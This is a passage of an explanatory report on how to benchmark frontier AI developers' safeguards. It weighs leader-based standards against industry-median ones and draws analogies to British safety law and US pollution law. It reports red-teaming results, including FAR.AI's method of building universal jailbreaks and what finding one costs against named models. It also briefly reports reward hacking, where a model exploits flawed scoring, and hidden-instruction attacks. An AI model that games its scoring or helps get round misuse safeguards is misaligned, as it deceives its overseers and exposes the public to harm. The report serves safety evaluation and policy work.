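# Leading developer or industry median: which benchmark for frontier AI safeguards

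## What a safeguard benchmark is

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model that can help a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a power grid, so developers apply safeguards, which are measures in or around the model meant to prevent serious harm. The strength of these safeguards varies between developers. A safeguard benchmark is a standard, based on what other developers do, for judging whether a particular developer does enough. The most demanding benchmark is the strongest safeguard that any developer has deployed, and a much milder one is whatever is typical of the industry.

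### Two families of safeguard

Deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting a model to do dangerous things for them. Weight security is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Both kinds of safeguard are common among developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and lists deployment safeguards in all twelve and weight security in eleven.

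The oldest deployment safeguard is refusal training. After the main training run, a developer trains the model further on examples of refusals, or rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer, until it declines harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that this changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. As a result, training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, and a cleverly reworded request (a jailbreak) can get round it.

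Developers therefore add misuse classifiers, which are separate models, or detectors inside the main model, that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They also monitor accounts so they can act against users whose requests look worrying, and they tier access so that only users they have checked get the riskiest capabilities. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective as attackers find new jailbreaks.

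These safeguards don't stop someone who steals the weights from running the model on their own machines, with no classifier and no account to close. RAND (2024), a non-profit research institute, estimated that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). It also defined five levels of weight security, based on how capable an attacker the system can probably stop.

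| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
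| SL5 | The same institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Each level specifies which attackers should be kept out and lists the measures that RAND's experts thought would do it. The lists include two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. A first revision of a standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared.

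RAND calls its lists of measures "benchmarks", which can be confusing because they rest on expert judgement about attackers, not on comparisons between developers. RAND also did not set the level that any developer must reach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI models. It similarly describes what it probably takes to stop a given attacker and leaves organisations to decide what needs protecting. The levels can be used to measure a developer's security, but someone still has to decide which level the developer must reach.

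### Four choices

In a hypothetical industry of five developers, one runs misuse classifiers on all its traffic and the other four do not. The figures below are invented and probably understate the use of classifiers, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors as now standard for frontier models.

| Developer | Classifiers on all traffic | Harmful requests stopped | Weight security | Best model |
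|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 95% | SL2 | At the frontier |
| B | No | 60% | SL3 | At the frontier |
| C | No | 50% | SL2 | At the frontier |
| D | No | 40% | SL2 | Behind the frontier |
| E | No | 30% | SL1 | Behind the frontier |

Anyone building a benchmark from this table has to decide which developers to compare, what to compare them on, which statistic to use, and which date to use.

People argue most about the choice of statistic. A leading-developer benchmark requires every developer to match the strongest safeguard that any developer has deployed, so B, C, D and E must all put classifiers on all their traffic. A typical-practice benchmark requires every developer to match what the median developer does. The median developer here runs no such classifiers, so no developer has to add them, and A could switch its own off and still comply. The average-of-best benchmark falls between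 these two and uses the average of a small group of top performers. If that group is A and B, only one of the two runs classifiers, and their average doesn't give a clear requirement. It could be read as a duty to screen half of all traffic, but then an attacker could keep trying until a request went through unscreened.

An average needs a quantity, so the choice of what to compare matters. A benchmark can be based on the measures a developer has installed (such as whether it runs classifiers) or on the results it achieves (such as the share of harmful requests it stops). Measured by results, the best developer stops 95% of harmful requests, the top two average 77.5%, and the median is 50%. The typical-practice benchmark now requires D and E to improve, because they fall below 50%, although it required nothing of them when it was based on classifiers. Under the leading-developer benchmark,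 B must now reach 95% but doesn't have to use A's method.

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state the results they require, such as preventing users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, and only then list the safeguards meant to achieve them. But results are harder for outsiders to see than the safeguards themselves. The share of attacks a developer stops depends on who attacked and how hard they tried, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

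Then there is the comparison group. If only developers with models at the frontier count, the group shrinks to A, B and C, and the median share of stopped requests rises from 50% to 60%. If ten small firms with no safeguards join the original five, the median drops to zero. The leading-developer benchmark barely notices such changes, because A is the best in every version of the group, but it does depend entirely on A being there. (Who sets the standard and who must meet it are separate matters, incidentally. A rule could take its median from A, B and C and still bind D and E.)

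The benchmark's date matters because safeguards change quickly. Suppose A switched on its classifiers in June. A benchmark fixed to the previous January would not require the other developers to have classifiers. A benchmark that moves with the industry would require them as soon as A has them if it follows the leader, or as soon as two more developers have them if it follows the median. A moving benchmark can also become weaker if A switches its classifiers off.

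Inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expect a new plant to meet current good practice and an existing plant to meet it as far as is reasonably practicable, according to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003). The same distinction can be applied to AI models, but how practicable an upgrade is depends on the safeguard. A developer can put a classifier in front of a model it released last year, but it cannot filter dangerous material out of that model's training data without training the model again.

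A benchmark becomes more complicated when it covers several safeguards. A has the best classifiers and B has the best weight security. Combining the best of each gives a composite benchmark, classifiers on all traffic plus SL3, which no developer in the table meets. The alternative is a whole-developer benchmark, which compares developers by their overall protection. This describes what a real developer has achieved, but somebody has to decide whether 95% and SL2 protect the public better than 60% and SL3, and the table has no common unit for that comparison.

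### Limits on risk and reasonable practicability

A benchmark is a relative standard, but absolute safety standards are also well established. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An equivalent for AI might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

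Under a limit like that, all five developers could fail, including A, or all five could pass, in which case C could justifiably ignore A's classifiers. A leading-developer benchmark rules out both outcomes. Its weakness is that the best developer always passes, however dangerous it is. An absolute limit would be better if anyone could measure the risks from AI properly. For now, Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are highly unreliable, and they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them.

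The other established approach is the test of reasonable practicability, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* places at the heart of the British health and safety system. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", not merely because the burden is larger than the benefit.

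Suppose that running classifiers on all traffic would cost developer B $10 million a year and prevent an average of $4 million a year in harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify the classifiers. Reasonable practicability would require them unless their cost, 2.5 times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate. If the threshold for this kind of risk is three times the benefit, B must install them. HSE has no formula for the threshold but holds that it may be higher for greater risks. HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular firm can afford the measure, on the ground that it owes all firms a level playing field.

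Some safety specialists want to bring this test to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk appears to be infinite, and it offers reasonable practicability as a way to ease the problem. On its own, this does not help much, because no finite cost could be disproportionate to an infinite harm, so every conceivable safeguard would become compulsory. With more modest harms the calculation is finite, but nobody knows what figure should take the place of the $4 million.

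Applying the test requires a benchmark. Even in ordinary workplaces, HSE's inspectors rarely weigh costs against risks themselves. HSE says they mostly compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, because whoever established that practice has already weighed its costs and risks. What others already do is evidence of what is practicable. If A screens all its traffic and stays in business, screening all traffic is technically possible and at least one developer can afford it. B can still argue that its case is different, but it has to explain how.

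If one developer uses classifiers, that shows they are feasible. Four developers' not using them is very little evidence to the contrary, because those developers may have found the cost excessive or never looked into it. HSE warns its inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of good practice. That warning is especially relevant to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

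A's conduct doesn't settle the matter either, because A may be spending far more than the risk warrants. HSE distinguishes "good practice", which satisfies the law, from "best practice", which usually means something above the legal minimum, so the test does not require every firm to match the leader's safeguards. It comes closer to doing so for high hazards, where a firm that has met good practice may still have to ask what further measures would reduce the risk, and take those that are reasonably practicable. The leader's safeguards are an obvious place to look for such measures.

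### Weak safeguards and weak models

People use the word "laggard" both for developers with weak safeguards and for developers with weak models. It is better to keep the word for a developer whose safeguards are weaker than those of its peers, however capable its models are. A developer whose models are less capable than the best is behind the frontier. In the table, C is a laggard at the frontier, while D and E are both laggards and behind the frontier. A sixth developer with a mediocre model and excellent classifiers would be behind the frontier without being a laggard.

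The difference matters because developers tie safeguards to capability. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger protection. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer first tests whether a model could enable severe harm, and applies the heavier safeguards only if the model crosses the threshold. So whether a missing classifier is a failing depends on what the model can do. C's model is as capable as A's, so the gap between them is hard to excuse. D's model may be unable to help anyone build a weapon, in which case a classifier would remove almost no risk, and D could fairly call even a moderate cost grossly disproportionate.

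The ambiguity also distorts the median. If D and E lack classifiers because their models don't need them, their practice is no evidence that C can do without one. A typical-practice benchmark that mixes the two kinds of developer will look lenient towards C only because some of the others don't need classifiers. D is excused only while its model stays below the threshold. Once it trains a model that crosses it, the lack of a classifier counts against D just as it does against C.

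## How developers' safeguards differ

A benchmark based on what other developers do requires knowing what they do. Some safeguards are fairly easy to check from outside. Anyone with an account can send a model harmful requests and see whether it answers, which tests its refusal training and misuse classifiers together. Outsiders can't legally try to steal the weights, so for weight security they mostly have to rely on what the developer says. Developers may also have safeguards they never mention.

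### Promises and disclosures

The large American developers' written safety policies look similar. METR checked developers' December 2025 policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contain all nine. The policy of xAI (also called SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models, contains six. It lacks conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

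A count like this doesn't show how strict each commitment is. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds and notes that xAI's policy relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so in practice the thresholds bind the company to very little.

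According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger thresholds. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its policy. METR's comparison covers version 2.2, so its table shows Anthropic's pledge as it stood before that change.

Some safeguards have better evidence behind them than a policy document. Timm, Struppek and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Their *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) records that Anthropic deployed misuse classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent two months later. It also cites evaluations by the AI Security Institute of how capable an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model are at hacking. For all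 five developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists older scores on HELM, a public set of tests from Stanford University.

| Developer | Misuse classifiers | Tiered access | Stated weight security | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deployed with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Restricted Mythos, then released the safeguarded Fable 5 to the public (June 2026) | Promised in its policy (December 2025) | HELM (November 2025), AI Security Institute (2026), FAR.AI (July 2026) |
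| OpenAI | Layered defences deployed with ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | – | Promised in its policy (December 2025) | HELM (November 2025), AI Security Institute (2026), FAR.AI (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Published work on detectors for Gemini (2026) | – | Promised in its policy (December 2025) | HELM (November 2025), FAR.AI (July 2026) |
| Meta | Promises deployment safeguards (December 2025) | – | Promised in its policy (December 2025) | HELM (November 2025), bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks (June 2026) |
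| xAI | Promises deployment safeguards (December 2025) | – | Promised in its policy (December 2025) | HELM (November 2025), FAR.AI (July 2026) |

A dash means that the table has no evidence either way, not that the developer gives everyone the same access. Developers can have good reasons to say little, since a detailed account of a classifier helps people who want to get around it. Counting silence as the absence of a safeguard will therefore penalise some developers for discretion, but assuming the safeguard exists will reward those that are hiding the lack of one. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking the companies privately, which the public can't do.

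All five developers have the same entry in the weight-security column, but this doesn't show that their security is the same, because a promise to protect the weights is compatible with almost any of RAND's five levels. If the column were the only evidence, a developer could meet a leading-developer benchmark for weight security with only a paragraph in a policy.

The last column also mixes different kinds of testing. HELM and FAR.AI tested whether models comply with harmful requests. The AI Security Institute's two evaluations assessed what the models could do, which helps to decide how strong the safeguards need to be but doesn't show how strong they are. Developers can also invite outsiders to test a model before release, and the Future of Life Institute singles out OpenAI for its strong external testing.

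### FAR.AI's jailbreak tests

FAR.AI's work comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of deployment safeguards. In the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against four developers' latest flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They did not test a Meta model.

They first wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific requests for information with little or no legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half were less technical but made the harmful intent plain. The team then collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

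Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If the attack worked on at least half, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

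| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks that the expert designed. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT. The previous models from those two developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either round, so the July result was probably not due to chance.

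The split between strong and weak models does not hold in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. Ten of the expert's biology attacks worked on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 matched Grok 4.3 or did worse. It looks as though xAI fixed the domain that worried it most, though Timm and colleagues don't establish why the biology result improved.

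The biology result is also somewhat doubtful because of how FAR.AI scored the answers. Three automated evaluators had to agree that a response was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 responses by hand, the evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the evaluators consistently missed a third of biology successes, an attack that worked on 90% of biology requests would score 60% and fail the 75% test.

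Missed jailbreaks are a less plausible explanation for the clean records of Claude and GPT. The staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end judged none to be a successful jailbreak. These models were earlier than the ones in the July comparison, but the result is some reassurance that the evaluators weren't overlooking many harmful answers.

A model can score zero and still give some harmful answers. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count as universal, though it might still be useful to a criminal. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. It also didn't check whether answers were correct, so a model that gives wrong instructions for making a bomb counts as broken, although the instructions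 may be useless. Timm and colleagues reply that recent research finds capable models lose little ability when jailbroken, and that the differences between models are too large for incorrect answers to reverse their ranking.

### What the dollar figures mean

For Grok and Gemini, the table gives the average cost of a universal jailbreak, which is FAR.AI's total spending on random search against the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok at an average of $58, which implies total spending of about $3,700, and 18 for Gemini at an average of $278, which implies about $5,000. The money went on API credits, which pay for requests sent to a model through the developer's programming interface.

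There is no such average for Claude and GPT because none of the attacks on them succeeded, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in every thousand such attacks would succeed. An attacker would then have to test more than 300 on average to find one that worked, which would cost at least $14,200. If no universal jailbreak of this type exists, the attacker would not find one at any cost.

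The $14,200 therefore partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, the bound would have been roughly ten times higher with the same safeguards. Grok and Gemini have the same lower bound in biology because random search found nothing there either, but that doesn't show that their biology safeguards are as strong as Claude's.

The "hundredfold" gap therefore compares an average with a lower bound, and it applies to Grok. The bound is about 245 times Grok's $58 but only about 51 times Gemini's $278. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. By that method, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581 in the four domains where they broke. If the attacker skips the cheap screening round and tests every candidate in full, the range is $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900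 to $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stays the same throughout, so it is more reliable than the exact prices, which depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker.

FAR.AI describes these results less carefully in its publicity than in its paper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement on its website, gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the paper estimates $206 for an attacker who stops at the first success. The announcement also claims that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the paper reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

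These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out wages, the chance of getting caught and everything a weapon requires besides information, so they are not the price of committing a crime. An attacker without the software might pay much more, though the 385 successes against Grok suggest that an attacker with the expert's skill might pay much less. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

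Along with the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences that developers already use. Claude and GPT withstood every attack the standard specifies, while Grok and Gemini did not.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is much broader than FAR.AI's test and includes Meta. It grades nine developers in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and graded it in each domain against absolute standards, not against the other companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

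| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
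| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta had moved up from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank do not measure changes in safeguards, because the index grades general safety practice. Its indicators include protection for whistleblowers, the military use of AI, the company's legal structure and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Some indicators concern safeguards, such as scores on refusal tests and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its refusals, but none of the 37 is devoted to weight security.

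OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C overall and a C+ for risk assessment on the index. In FAR.AI's test a few weeks later, the expert-guided attacks produced 231 universal jailbreaks against Google's model and none against OpenAI's. A company can assess risks reasonably well and publish a decent amount about them while running a weak classifier. Someone who used the index as a safeguard benchmark would miss this difference and treat the two companies as near-equals.

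The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Information sharing is one of the six domains, and the institute used a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of those four received an F. Companies with poor practices may be less inclined to answer surveys, but a company with better practices than it discloses could also get a worse grade than it deserves. For xAI at least, the poor grade fits what happened when FAR.AI attacked Grok 4.5.

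The leading developer always passes a benchmark based on its own safeguards, and the leader in this index, Anthropic, has a C+. If the other developers matched Anthropic, they would reach a level that these experts consider mediocre.

### Wrongly refused requests

All 360 requests in FAR.AI's test were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place despite being useless. A developer can improve its refusal of dangerous biology questions by refusing most biology questions, but students, doctors and researchers would then have many legitimate questions refused.

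Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. The company adapted four of the index's five tests from public ones and designed the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common jailbreaks.

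Scale AI's *Fortress* describes one of the public tests, also called FORTRESS. Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates AI training data, had experts write more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless counterpart. A model gets one score for how harmful its answers are and another for how often it refuses the harmless requests, and lower is better on both.

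Combining refusal rates on harmful requests with answer rates on harmless ones can change which developer leads. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while a second refuses 90% and answers 95%. The first leads on refusals alone, but the second leads by 92 to 85 in an average that counts refusals double. (These numbers and the double weight are invented for illustration.) A leading-developer benchmark based only on refusals would make other developers copy the first model, including its refusal of 40% of harmless requests.

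The HELM scores of November 2025 are modest evidence that a model can refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more safe ones. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. Both scored 0.97 on XSTest, which researchers designed to catch models that refuse safe requests because they sound unsafe. However, XSTest is easy for modern models, and all six that the Future of Life Institute listed scored at least 0.95. Requests from real virologists and security engineers are harder to handle, because their questions can be word for word the same as an attacker's.

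The Artificial Analysis index also has limits. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids disputes about bias or politics but leaves out many of the borderline requests where wrongful refusals are most likely. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, but it tests open-weight models without any separate classifier, assuming a motivated attacker would run them that way. It measures only refusals, so developers get no credit for securing model weights or for catching abusers afterwards.

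### Different leaders on different measures

Averages can hide the differences that matter most for a benchmark. HELM's safety score averages five tests, and in November 2025 xAI scored 0.14 below OpenAI. On HarmBench, one of the five, xAI was 0.58 behind. The gap in the average was smaller because nearly every model did well on the other four tests.

Even the top two developers rank differently depending on the type of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports results from a second Stanford benchmark, on which OpenAI scored 0.93 overall and Anthropic 0.90. OpenAI scored much higher on system and operational risks (0.98 to 0.81), while Anthropic scored higher on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) and slightly higher on societal risks. Neither developer would have met a composite benchmark that took the best score in each category.

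The newest results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 measures and is run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports the tracker's figures for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. But Google came first in resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time.

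Reward hacking is a fault in a model's behaviour and has little to do with safeguards against misuse, so these results don't quite show one developer's safeguards ranking both first and last. The two Google results also come from different models. Part of the difference may therefore be between two Google products, and anyone comparing whole developers has to decide which product represents the company. These results also age quickly. By December 2026 the tracker was testing Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, all newer than the models in FAR.AI's July comparison.

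FAR.AI did not test a Meta model, and the missing result could have changed the typical-practice benchmark. Random search found 0, 0, 18 and 63 universal jailbreaks in the four models FAR.AI tested. If a Meta model had also yielded none, the median of the five developers would have been zero, making the typical-practice benchmark as strict as the leading-developer benchmark. If the Meta model had yielded 18 or more, the median would have been 18 and Gemini would have passed. The HELM scores suggest the second outcome, since Meta and Google were almost level on HarmBench, at 0.66 and 0.65. But those scores are for models from 2025, so they are a weak basis for guessing how a newer Meta model would have done.

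## Best-performer standards in US pollution law

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based pollution limits on how little the best plants in an industry release, and applied those limits to other plants. It does this under both the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but the methods differ, and lawsuits have tested several parts of the Clean Air Act's formula.

### The Clean Air Act

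Until 1990 the Clean Air Act had an absolute standard for toxic air pollutants, under which EPA had to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". NACAA (2012), the national association of state and local air pollution agencies, counted only seven pollutants regulated this way in twenty years. Judge Sentelle (2018), in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, attributed this to uncertainty about which pollutants endanger health. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and, in section 112 of the Act, told EPA to start from what the best plants already achieve. AI risks are also hard to estimate, which is a similar reason to start from what developers already do.

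Under Section 112, EPA first sets a floor for each pollutant, which is the weakest limit the law allows. A new source (a kiln or boiler, for example) must at least match the best-controlled similar source. Existing sources must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% of those for which EPA has data, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. EPA does not consider cost when setting the floor. It then considers whether a stricter limit is achievable, given cost, energy use and other environmental effects. If one is, EPA must set it.

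Suppose an industry has 100 kilns. The best emits 1 gram of a pollutant per tonne of bricks, and the best twelve emit 3 grams on average. New kilns may then emit no more than 1 gram and existing kilns no more than 3. If a filter could get existing kilns down to 2 grams at a reasonable cost, EPA would have to lower their limit to 2. In practice, most limits can stay at these floors. When EPA regulated furnaces that burn hazardous waste, it set 49 floors and adopted stricter limits in only five cases.

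The Act also keeps a sudden improvement at a few plants from immediately tightening the limits for all the others. When EPA averages the best 12%, it leaves out sources that first reached an especially strict emission rate in roughly the 18 months before it proposed the rule. The same delay would be long in AI, where Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 in about thirteen months.

Eight years after setting these standards, EPA must assess the risk that remains. If a carcinogen still gives the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA must set a further standard. Even the best performers can fail this one, because it is based on risk rather than on their own results. Congress used the relative standard to start reductions and kept an absolute one for later.

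### The Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act also has two steps for existing plants, but they come years apart. According to an EPA manual, the original 1972 deadlines gave industrial plants until July 1977 to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available", and until July 1983 to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". EPA took the first standard to mean the average of the best existing performance by well-run plants.

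EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* describes two stages in setting these limits. In the first, the agency compares the total cost of a technology with the pollution it would prevent. In the second, it looks for the best performance that the industry can economically achieve. EPA therefore considers cost at both stages, but not when it sets a Clean Air Act floor. At either stage, plants can meet the limits without installing the technology EPA had in mind.

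Under an exception in the first stage, EPA can require more than any plant in an industry currently does if all of them perform poorly and the technology is practical for them. A similar exception would be useful for AI, since the top developer in the Future of Life Institute's index has only a C+.

### What the best achieve or what all could achieve

In two cases, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided whether EPA could weaken a floor because some plants can't do what the best plants do.

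In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's method of setting emission floors for furnaces that burn hazardous waste. For each pollutant, EPA had taken the best 12% of sources and identified the main control technology among the better half of them. It had then set the floor at the worst emission level among all sources that used this technology properly. EPA argued that any source with the right technology should be able to meet the floor, but the court held that Congress had based the floor on what the best sources achieve.

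The choice made a big difference, because sources with the same kind of equipment can have very different emissions. In an early EPA analysis, dioxin levels within one such group ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic metre, a factor of 7,700. EPA thought combustion quality and waste content might explain some of this variation. A rule that only required AI developers to have misuse classifiers would have the same problem. Google and Anthropic have both worked on such classifiers, but FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5.

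EPA faced the same objection with brick kilns. It first proposed to base the floor for large existing kilns on the devices with the lowest emissions. Manufacturers replied that some kilns had no sewer to take the waste water from one type of device and that other types would disrupt production. EPA then dropped all these devices from its ranking and used the next best technology. The D.C. Circuit threw out the standards in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), holding that EPA could not get around the earlier ruling by redefining the best performers as those that every kiln could match.

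Some kilns pollute less because the clay near them is cleaner, and hauling clay over long distances is impractical. EPA wanted to exclude this kind of luck and count only deliberate steps to reduce emissions when identifying the best performers, but the court held that the law didn't require the reductions to be deliberate. This rule would be awkward to apply to AI. A model that knows little chemistry gives criminals little help with chemical weapons even if it has no safeguards. If a benchmark measured only how much help criminals got, that model's developer might set the standard, and the developer of a more capable model might have to make it worse at chemistry to comply.

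Judge Williams agreed with the 2007 ruling but pointed out a paradox. The Act is written on the assumption that the second step, which considers cost, will produce limits at least as strict as the floor. But if a plant could match the best performers only at ruinous cost, the floor is stricter than any limit that could be called achievable. He suggested that EPA could reduce this problem by dividing sources into suitable subcategories.

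It can also be unclear what a plant has "achieved". When EPA asked manufacturers for data for its next kiln rule, Kohler, which makes sinks and toilets, switched on a scrubber it had taken out of service. Sentelle writes that EPA counted that kiln among the best performers. Kohler and other manufacturers challenged the new rule and lost. An AI developer could similarly turn on a classifier for a test without running it for ordinary customers, so a benchmark should specify whether it counts safeguards used in tests or only those in ordinary use.

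EPA issued its first rule on kilns in 2003, the court threw it out in 2007, EPA replaced it in 2015, and the court sent the replacement back for more work in 2018. The standard was still unsettled fifteen years after the first rule, and a standard for AI safeguards that took that long would be of little use.

### Allowing for variation

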